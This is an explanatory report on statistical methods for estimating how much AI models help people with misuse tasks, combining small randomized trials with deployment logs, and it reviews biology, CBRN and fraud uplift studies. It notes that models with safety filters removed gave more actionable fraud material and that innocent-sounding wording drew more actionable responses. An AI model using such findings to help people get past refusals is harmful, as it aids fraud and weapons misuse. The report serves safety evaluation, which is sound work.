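# Estimating AI uplift on misuse tasks by combining small randomized trials with deployment logs

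## What is uplift, and why combine a trial with usage logs?

Uplift is how much access to an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a task. AI companies and government institutes measure it to judge whether a model would make it easier to cause serious harm, for instance in biology or computer security. Testing people on a real attack would be unethical, so they usually set a harmless task that requires similar skills.

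Two kinds of data can help estimate uplift. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers recruit people, give the model to a randomly chosen group, and count who succeeds. Deployment logs are a company's records of how people use the model after release. Trials are sound but small, while logs are enormous but cover people who chose for themselves whether and how to use the model. Statisticians have worked for decades on ways to combine a noisy but trustworthy estimate with a precise but doubtful one, and uplift is a natural place to try them.

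### One person, two outcomes

A model's effect on one person attempting one task is the difference between her result with the model and the result she would have had in the same week without it. Y(1) denotes her result with the model and Y(0) her result without it, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is 1 if she succeeds only with the model, −1 if the model causes her to fail at a task she would have managed alone, and 0 if it makes no difference.

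We can observe only one of the two weeks. If she has the model, we don't observe Y(0), and having her repeat the task without the model does not recover it, because she has already had practice. So no data set, however large, contains her individual effect.

Average uplift is easier to estimate than one person's uplift. Uplift in a population is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over its members. That equals the share who would succeed if everyone had the model, minus the share who would succeed if nobody did, and researchers can estimate the two shares from different people. But an average can hide individual effects that cancel out. Hernán and Robins, in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), imagine 20 relatives of Zeus who might receive heart transplants. The operation would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die, so the average effect is zero even though the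 operation changes the outcome for twelve. Similarly, if 18 people in 100 would succeed without a model and 30 would succeed with it, the model might help 12 and hinder none, or help 20 and hinder 8. The success rates in a trial would be the same in both cases.

The ratio of those rates is 30/18, or about 1.7. As explained in the textbook, the difference between two rates, unlike their ratio, is the average of the individual effects, so the percentage point is the natural unit for uplift.

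An uplift figure means little unless we know whose success it measures, at which task, with which model and compared with what. Together, these choices define the estimand, the quantity being estimated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers fix the estimand before they collect data, since otherwise they can choose which effect to report after seeing the results. For example, the effect of being offered a model differs from the effect of using it, because some people ignore the offer. The estimand also depends on what the control group can use. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, one of whom observed that a control group always has some technology available. Uplift over a search engine is a different quantity from uplift over last year's chatbot,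 and either can be negative.

### Ways of being wrong

Randomization means letting chance decide who gets the treatment. If a gardener tosses a coin for each tomato plant to decide whether it gets a new fertiliser, the two groups will be alike on average, not only in things she could have measured, such as soil and sunlight, but also in things she never thought of.

Chance still affects the result. Fifty tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 25 heads, and the share of heads typically differs from 50 percent by about 7 percentage points. This typical difference is called the standard error, and its square is the variance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

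Confounding arises when people choose for themselves and some difference between them affects both the choice and the outcome. Hormone replacement therapy is the standard cautionary example. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a pooled analysis of observational studies found that women taking combined estrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of heart disease of women who did not. The Women's Health Initiative, a trial with over 16,000 participants, later assigned the therapy at random and found more heart disease among women given it, at a ratio of 1.29. Women who chose the therapy had been leaner, better educated, less likely to smoke and more likely to exercise, according to *Getting It Right*. Confounding was probably not the only problem. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* points to a design flaw in an influential observational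 study, which compared non-users with women already established on the therapy, whereas the trial followed women from the time they started it.

Bias is the part of an error that does not average out. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kilos too high on average has a bias of 2 kilos. Suppose its readings also have a standard deviation of about 1 kilo, while a second scale is right on average but has a standard deviation of 3 kilos. Statisticians compare such instruments by their mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which equals variance plus squared bias. This is 1 + 4 = 5 for the first scale and 9 + 0 = 9 for the second, so the biased scale is better for a single weighing.

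Average a hundred weighings and the answer changes. The variances fall to a hundredth of what they were, which leaves the jumpy scale with a mean squared error of 0.09 and the heavy one with 4.01. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the truth as the data grow, as the average from the jumpy scale does and the average from the heavy scale never will. (Books on causal inference also use "consistency" for an unrelated assumption, that the result a person is seen to get is her potential outcome under the treatment she received.)

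### A trial and a set of logs that disagree

The numbers in this example are invented, though the trial is of ordinary size: the median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. An evaluator recruits 100 people and randomizes them into two arms of 50. With the model 15 succeed, and without it 9 do. The trial estimate of uplift, T, is therefore 30 − 18 = 12 points. Each arm adds p(1 − p)/n to the variance, where p is its success rate and n its size, so the standard error of T is

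sT = √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions of the trial, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true uplift. Here the interval runs from about −4.6 to 28.6 points. At the low end, the model slightly hinders people, and at the high end, it raises the share who can do the task from less than a fifth to nearly half. An evaluator deciding whether the model needs extra safeguards could defend either answer. Real trials have this problem too, including the laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which was too small for statistically significant results. Recruiting more people narrows the interval, but slowly. At these success rates, an interval of plus or minus 4 points would require about 860 people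 per arm.

The company that makes the model also has usage logs. Its analysts compare success with and without the model, adjust for the differences between users that the logs record, and get a log estimate, L, of 25 points. Its standard error, sL, is 1 point, roughly what a comparison of 4,000 people with the model and 4,000 without would give. The 95% interval runs from 23 to 27 points. Taken at face value, this estimate establishes that uplift is large.

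But the 25-point estimate may be biased, however precise it is. If the people who use the model for such tasks are also more skilled or more determined, in ways the logs do not record, then part of the 25 points comes from their skill or determination rather than from the model. Log bias is the difference between the value L converges to and the estimand. Confounding can cause it, and so can a mismatch between the people or outcomes in the logs and those the evaluator cares about.

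T is free of confounding as long as the randomization holds up. Control participants who secretly use a chatbot would undermine it. Even a flawless trial measures uplift for volunteers, who may differ from attackers, so anyone using T has to argue that this uplift is close enough to the estimand.

### Why larger logs leave the bias alone

Suppose the true uplift is 15 points. The log bias is then 10 points, and the mean squared error, in squared points, is as follows.

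| Data | Standard error | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs as they stand | 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Logs 4 times as large | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 100.25 |
| Logs 100 times as large | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |
| Trial alone | 8.5 | 72.25 | 0 | 72.25 |

Collecting a hundred times as many logs reduces the mean squared error of the estimate from them by less than one percent. The interval narrows from 23–27 to 24.8–25.2, but both intervals exclude the true value of 15. With this much bias, records on 8,000 people are about as useful as a trial with 35 people per arm.

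If the logs are biased by 3 points, their mean squared error drops to 1 + 9 = 10, and a trial would need about 360 people per arm to match it. The logs and the trial are equally accurate when the bias is about 8.4 points. So the logs may be much more accurate than the trial or less accurate, depending on their bias, which can't be estimated from the logs alone.

Survey research offers real cases, because its estimates can sometimes be checked against the truth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey, which collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. Another, a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people,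 was off by 4.2 points at that stage, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the algebra behind such failures. The error of a sample average is exactly the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, σ is the spread of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. Meng estimates ρ at about −0.005 for people who reported voting for Donald Trump in a large 2016 election survey. Even this small correlation matters. If the data include 1 percent of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) and σ is near 0.5, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size.

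Usage logs are worse than these surveys in one respect. A survey that reached everybody would have no error, because the formula gives zero when f reaches 1. Logs that covered everybody would still show each person only with the model or only without it, and people would still have chosen whether to use it.

### Checking the logs against the trial

One option is to discard the logs and rely on the trial alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes close to this, classing usage logs and deployment data as support for correlational claims only and reserving causal claims for randomized designs. That seems right for logs on their own, but when a trial already exists, discarding the logs leaves the evaluator with a wide interval, 33 points in the example. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet,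 Mayer and colleagues, 2020) reviews a large literature on using both sources together, partly because observational data often resemble the population of interest better than a trial's recruits do.

Averaging the two estimates by their precision, as if neither were biased, makes the opposite mistake. It would put nearly 99 percent of the weight on the logs and give 24.8 points, so the trial would barely affect the result. Meng warns against this because a small, high-quality source deserves far more weight than its size suggests. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, say that when the bias is unknown, a better rule should do nearly as well as the precision-weighted average if the bias is small, and its worst-case error should stay bounded however large the bias gets. Some methods have such guarantees. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026)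 proves that its way of borrowing from observational data does almost no worse than the trial alone.

These rules all use the trial to determine how far to trust the logs. The evaluator computes the discrepancy, D = L − T, relies heavily on the logs when D is small, and relies on them less as it grows. D is the only direct evidence of log bias, and it equals that bias on average when T is unbiased. In the example, D is 13 points. If the trial and the logs are independent samples, the standard error of D is sD = √(sT² + sL²), here √(8.5² + 1²) or about 8.6, which gives a 95% interval for the log bias of roughly −4 to 30 points. The logs could therefore be almost unbiased, or their whole 25-point estimate could be an artefact. More log data would barely narrow this interval, because sD can never be smaller than sT, so a trial that is too small to estimate the uplift precisely can't estimate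 the bias precisely either.

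## What have uplift trials found, and how precise are they?

Real uplift trials are about as imprecise as the hypothetical trial with 50 people per arm. The largest laboratory trial was inconclusive about whether AI models help novices at all, while a study of computer-based tasks found a clear gain. Both studies tested models from 2025.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus then-current large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.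 The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had to work out how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without being given instructions.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three of those tasks. Four people did so with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

That interval is about half as wide as the one in the running example, mainly because success was rare, which makes p(1 − p)/n small. The ratio of the two success rates is much less certain, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter. For a rare and very harmful ability, the ratio may matter more than the difference, since an extra 6.9 points would roughly double the number of people who have it.

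Growing cells was much easier. Of the participants with the models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a gain of 13.6 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 28.1). People with the models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks, including two simpler ones, and estimated that the models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The most likely interpretation is that the models help modestly, but the trial doesn't establish that they help.

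The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was far smaller. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, none with wet-lab experience, spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 succeeded and one without it did, an uplift of 40 percentage points. After a second attempt, the counts were four and three, an uplift of 20 points. With five people per arm, one person's result changes the estimate by 20 points.

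### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and coding problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and others used the internet alone. Model access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

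The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds at a 5% success rate by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level. With the control rate fixed at 5%, the interval corresponds to an uplift of roughly 7 to 22 percentage points. On one test, about human pathogens, the average score did rise about fourfold, from 0.104 to 0.413.

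These results rest on fewer people than the total suggests. Ten participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while the other 47 typically did one coding task each. Those ten may differ from other novices, and having them answer more questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

The table gives results from the laboratory trials and the computer-based study in the same units. Hong and colleagues report their own intervals. The pilot's were calculated from its counts using the same method, Newcombe's, which works better with small numbers than the simple formula does.

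| Outcome | With model | Without | Uplift, points | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three main tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 | 17 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 | 30 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 | 24 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 | 23 |
| Los Alamos pilot: first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 | −16 to 73 | 89 |
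| Within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 | −31 to 60 | 91 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 | −32 to 60 | 92 |
| Zhang and colleagues: all tests | about 18% | about 5% | about 13 | about 7 to 22 | about 14 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. The pilot is compatible with almost anything short of serious harm to performance.

### Trials by AI developers

In a larger Amazon study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts played attackers planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. In each of the four domains, one group of 35 to 49 people planned with an unreleased model, another planned with the internet alone, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts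 then scored the plans without knowing which came from people with model access.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if scores for both new and revised plans rose by at least a tenth of the scale and the increases were statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met that rule. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

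Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the comparison of revised plans counts any improvement from a second day's work as uplift. The comparison of new plans avoids this problem, and requiring both comparisons to show uplift gives some protection. The outcome was a score rather than success or failure, so the results don't give uplift in percentage points. If the outcome had been success or failure, with a success rate near 50%, groups of this size would give an interval of about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

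Other developers' trials are mostly much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which ten people used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With ten people per group and success rates near 50%, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 44 percentage points either way.

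Reflection's trial compares the company's model with another AI model, so it measures only how much the release would add to the help already available. This added help may be zero even if both models help people a great deal.

The same caution applies to one result from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic described two biology uplift trials in the model's system card, its published report on the model's testing. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that card, reports that people using Mythos Preview to write a virology protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more, but the gap between the two models does not measure uplift over the internet.

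Older trials are now mainly of historical interest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans from 15 teams, using models from summer 2023, and also found no significant difference.

Biology dominates this evidence and was the main subject of six of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners. Three of the 16 will probably never be made public because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial worried that its practice environments did not resemble real networks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The biology figures can't be used to estimate uplift in cyberattacks or fraud, because the tasks and skills differ.

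### Why the trials stay small

Laboratory trials take a lot of people's time. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent about 22,600 paid hours in the laboratory, estimated from average attendance. The researchers also needed a fully equipped biosafety laboratory, and staff to carry samples to assessors who did not know which arm each sample came from. The Los Alamos team estimates that designing, approving and running even a modest trial can take months, too long to repeat for every new model.

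When success is rare, a trial needs more participants to detect the same relative uplift. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high. The control group's success rate was 6.6%, and a trial would need about 350 people per arm to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

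An easier task would help, unless it is so easy that nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, which leaves little room to measure a benefit from the model. The Los Alamos team had this problem, partly because experts helped participants who got stuck, and it recommends tasks that very few people can finish unaided. The larger trial had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone finished even with the models. One remedy is to record intermediate steps as well as final success. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the group with models than in the control group.

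Suitable participants are also scarce. Amazon invited over 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 were usable after screening for education and experience. Researchers cannot recruit would-be attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives and constraints, as Paskov and colleagues point out.

Safety limits what researchers may test. The Los Alamos team argues that a task must remain safe even if a novice makes a likely mistake. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and split the work into tasks that were not dangerous even in combination. They also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. So even a larger trial of this kind would measure uplift on a substitute for the real task.

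The Los Alamos team concludes that uplift trials should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on describing how people use the models. That makes sense for finding out where a model misleads people, such as when an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But an evaluator who wants to weigh a trial against usage logs needs an estimate and its standard error, which a description doesn't provide.

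### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

The trials' results differ less in percentage points than in ratios. Uplift was 13.6 percentage points on the cell-growing task and about 13 in the computer-based study. But the control group succeeded 55% of the time on the cell-growing task and only 5% of the time in the computer-based study, so the success rate with AI was 1.25 times the control rate in the former and about 3.5 times in the latter. The computer-based study contrasts more clearly with the harder laboratory tasks, where control success was also low but the models made little visible difference.

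One explanation is that a novice could do well on a written task by passing on the model's answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.492 and the novices with models scored 0.253. In a laboratory, someone still has to keep the cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

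Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. An expert might have caught the errors, which would help explain why a model can do well on a benchmark of expert-written questions but be of limited use to a beginner.

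Measured uplift also depends on the control group's resources. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared (participants scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without). They suggest that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, part of the uplift on other written tests may come from finding the right source quickly. The evidence is weak, since participants on this task also missed part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

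Written tests provide evidence about planning and troubleshooting, which an attacker would need, while laboratory trials provide evidence about whether a person can carry out the work. Neither kind of trial is simply more accurate, and AI could produce a large uplift on written tests but a small one in the laboratory.

### What can bias a trial

Randomization balances the two arms only at the start, and participants in the control group may later use AI anyway. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where people who don't get the drug usually have no way to obtain it. Suppose one control participant in five secretly uses a model and gets its full benefit. A true uplift of 15 points would then appear as 12, and recruiting more people would not correct the error.

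Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and asked about use afterwards. Four of the 76 admitted to using AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat because they were paid hourly, with no bonus for correct answers. That pay scheme also gave participants less reason to persist with a hard question than a determined attacker would have.

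Dropout can undo the balance that randomization creates between the arms. In the laboratory trial, 13 people with the models and 12 without either left early or missed too many sessions. Among those who attended regularly, the uplift in growing cells was 17.2 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 31.8, which excludes zero. This figure may be more relevant to attackers, who may be more persistent than volunteers, but it could be biased because the models may have affected who stayed. The similar dropout numbers are reassuring, though different kinds of people may have left each arm. The estimate for everyone randomized avoids this bias while still including people who gave up.

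Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated between having a model and not having one, in a fixed order rather than at random. Alternation removes differences between people, but practice or a change in the questions could still favour one condition. Participants in all these trials also knew whether they had a model, which may have changed how hard they tried. Researchers can hide the assignment from the people who score the results, as Hong and colleagues did, but not from the participants.

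Skill at using AI varies widely and may matter a great deal. Random assignment balances it on average, so it mainly adds noise and limits who the results apply to. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, yet 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the interval was wide enough to include a substantial benefit. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. If so, a trial of beginners would underestimate what the same model could help them do later.

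Models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Claude Opus 4 arrived halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, though only 11% of participants used it. The practitioner with the cybersecurity trial noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. If a change reaches everyone in the model group at once, the comparison between arms remains fair, but it measures uplift from a changing set of tools. If it reaches some people earlier than others, the group no longer receives a single treatment.

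### Reading the results after the models have moved on

Developers have since replaced all the models in the laboratory trials and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the weak laboratory result offers little reassurance about current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using that result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill with them will improve. Their upper limit of about 2.6-fold for a typical task applies to novices using mid-2025 models. The pilot with ChatGPT o1 is useful mainly for showing that such a trial is possible.

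The gains on written tests are more likely to have grown than to have disappeared. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with the 2025 models scored 0.277 on a virology test. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 working alone, according to *Section 2*, so someone who copied its answers might do about twice as well, if the two versions of the test are comparable. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. That assessment guides the company's precautions but is not an estimate of uplift.

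The comparison group changes too, because a control group with no AI becomes less realistic as AI spreads into search engines and ordinary software. Uplift estimates from an old trial and from a new model's logs would therefore differ even if the logs had no confounding, because they would measure different things.

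## What can deployment logs show about uplift, and how does user selection distort it?

Deployment logs have two gaps that matter for estimating uplift. They don't include people who worked without the model, and they rarely show whether a user succeeded, because they don't record what she does with the answer after the conversation ends.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has both gaps. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it tries to measure uplift as the harm people caused with AI beyond what they would have caused without it. The company could observe much of what these people did with its model, Claude, but investigators had to judge what they would have done without it. For example, they judged that some campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That judgement may well be right,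 but it has no standard error. A log estimate, L, requires a comparison group and a measure of success.

### Stand-ins for a control group

A developer can compare people using an older model with people using a newer one if the two models attract similar people with similar tasks, but they may not. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of Claude's usage logs, Anthropic (2026) warns that people may bring harder versions of a task to a better model, which would hide a real improvement. People also choose models partly by task when several are available. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that paying users chose Opus, then the most capable class of Claude models, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure uplift over the older model, not over having no AI.

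Researchers can compare the periods before and after a model's release or a change to its safeguards. This works if nothing else that affects success changed at the same time. But the mix of users can shift within months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer service, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The developer's detection can change too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

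Analysts can partly correct for such shifts by tracking a task that the release or safeguard did not affect, then subtracting the change in success at that task from the change at the task being studied. This assumes that success at both tasks would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People blocked by a stricter safeguard may also switch to another company's model and succeed there, which the first company's logs would not show.

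Comparing users who turn on an optional feature, such as web search, with users who leave it off gives the effect of that feature, provided that the two groups don't otherwise differ in ways the logs miss. The comparison doesn't give the effect of the model itself, because both groups have the model.

Estimating uplift over having no model requires outside data on non-users, people who attempted the same task without the model, such as students who took a course before chatbots existed. The 4,000 people without the model in the running example would have to come from such data. The comparison assumes that non-users resemble the model's users, that their task was equally hard, and that their success was judged by the same standard. The last assumption is difficult to meet when users' success is scored from transcripts, because non-users have no transcripts.

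A developer can avoid self-selection by giving a feature or a new model to randomly chosen users, in effect running a trial inside the product. Ordinary logs also contain some randomness. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that AI systems choose their outputs partly by chance, so routine use produces many small experiments, which analysts can use if the company records two extra elements of each interaction. Two people who make the same request may get different answers, and comparing what happens next shows whether some difference between the answers mattered. This comparison doesn't show the effect of access, since both people got an answer.

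### Scoring transcripts in place of outcomes

Logs rarely record what happened after a conversation, so analysts usually have an AI model judge the transcript. For the Economic Index, Claude itself assesses whether each conversation succeeded. Anthropic's researchers compared such ratings with a human's on a small set of conversations and describe them as directionally accurate but not exact.

By this measure, 67% of conversations on the consumer service succeeded in November 2025, compared with 49% of requests through the interface for software developers. Part of that gap may arise because the company's developer data consist of single exchanges, some from the middle of a longer session, while its consumer transcripts include the follow-up messages in which people correct mistakes.

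For misuse, a scorer needs a more specific standard than "success", and the UK AI Security Institute developed one for fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers three scenarios that the researchers worked on with law enforcement experts: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. The researchers sent fixed series of twelve prompts to 14 models and graded 20,088 responses. Their actionability scale gives 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information, 3 for a draft that needs more work, 4 for material ready for immediate use, 5 for a tool that carries out tasks with human oversight, and 6 for a tool that does so with almost no oversight.

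Of the responses, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. Among responses from models whose safety training had been removed, 22.5% scored 4 or higher. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the responses. Its agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves.

Because the researchers wrote all the prompts in advance, users' choices could not distort the comparison between models. But no users took part, so the evaluation measures what models write, not what people achieve with it. No one attempted the tasks with an ordinary search engine either. Mai and colleagues instead had experts judge what a search would find, and they recommend adding human comparisons in future. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence about current ones.

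An evaluator could apply the same scale to real transcripts, but a high score would not mean that the user completed the task. A convincing message still has to reach someone who believes it, and the money has to arrive. Guru and colleagues say that their risk score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without any known victim.

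Scoring errors can push an uplift estimate in either direction. Suppose that 30% of people with a model and 18% of people without one succeed at a task. A grader who passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures in both groups would report success rates of 41% and 32.6%, so the true uplift of 12 points would appear as 8.4. If model-written failures are more polished and the grader passes 30% of them, the reported rate with the model rises to 48% and the apparent uplift to 15.4 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of this problem in trials as well, since AI can raise scores through fluency or length.

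### How users select themselves into the logs

Even with a perfect measure of success, differences in who uses the model, and for what, would still distort estimates of uplift. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose familiarity with a project affects both which assistant she uses and whether the resulting code works.

Skill usually biases uplift estimates upward, because capable people may be quicker to adopt a strong model. In the March edition of the Economic Index, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Comparing people within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls for model, type of use and country brought it back to about 4. Anthropic can't tell from these data whether experience taught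 these people to use Claude well or more capable people joined earlier.

Task difficulty often distorts the logs in the opposite direction. People have less reason to use a model for tasks they can easily do alone, so the logged tasks may be harder than the ones people do unaided. In the January data, success in the developer interface fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A helpful model could therefore appear useless, or even harmful, if people turn to it only when they are stuck. But people also avoid giving a model tasks they expect it to fail, which, as Anthropic notes, makes its success rate look better than it would on all tasks.

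Persistent people succeed more often with or without a model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. So if model users are more determined than non-users, comparing success per person overstates uplift. Comparing success per conversation might not, because it also counts the persistent person's failures. Logs of long-standing users are also skewed, because those who found the model useless have left. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias in its data on experienced users.

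Refusals can bias the estimate either way, depending on how analysts treat them. Counting a refusal as a failure understates uplift if the person rephrases the request and succeeds in a later conversation. Excluding refused requests can overstate uplift, because the people whose requests got through may be unusually skilled at wording them. Wording had a large effect in the fraud evaluation, where responses to identity theft prompts averaged 1.17 on the actionability scale when the prompts stated a criminal purpose and 1.89 when they sounded innocent.

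Bans can make uplift look too small, because a banned user's record stops partway through a task that she may finish elsewhere. Researchers may also never see the misuse. The January Economic Index, for example, excluded conversations flagged as possible safety violations and, for privacy, any category with too few conversations or accounts. Both rules are sensible for a study of ordinary work, but they remove the conversations that a misuse evaluator needs.

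An average over only banned accounts has the opposite problem and would probably overstate how much the model helps a typical attacker. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because they had enough detail about what each had done, which probably favours people who relied heavily on the model. Anthropic says the cases in its September threat report are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse.

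Malicious users also hide their purpose, and the most skilled are probably the best at it. If so, the users a developer identifies as malicious are less skilled on average than the ones it misses, and their success rate underestimates the rate for all malicious users. An uplift estimate based on the identified users could be too low or too high, depending on whether the model helps more skilled or less skilled users more. Logs from the identified users alone can't show which group benefits more.

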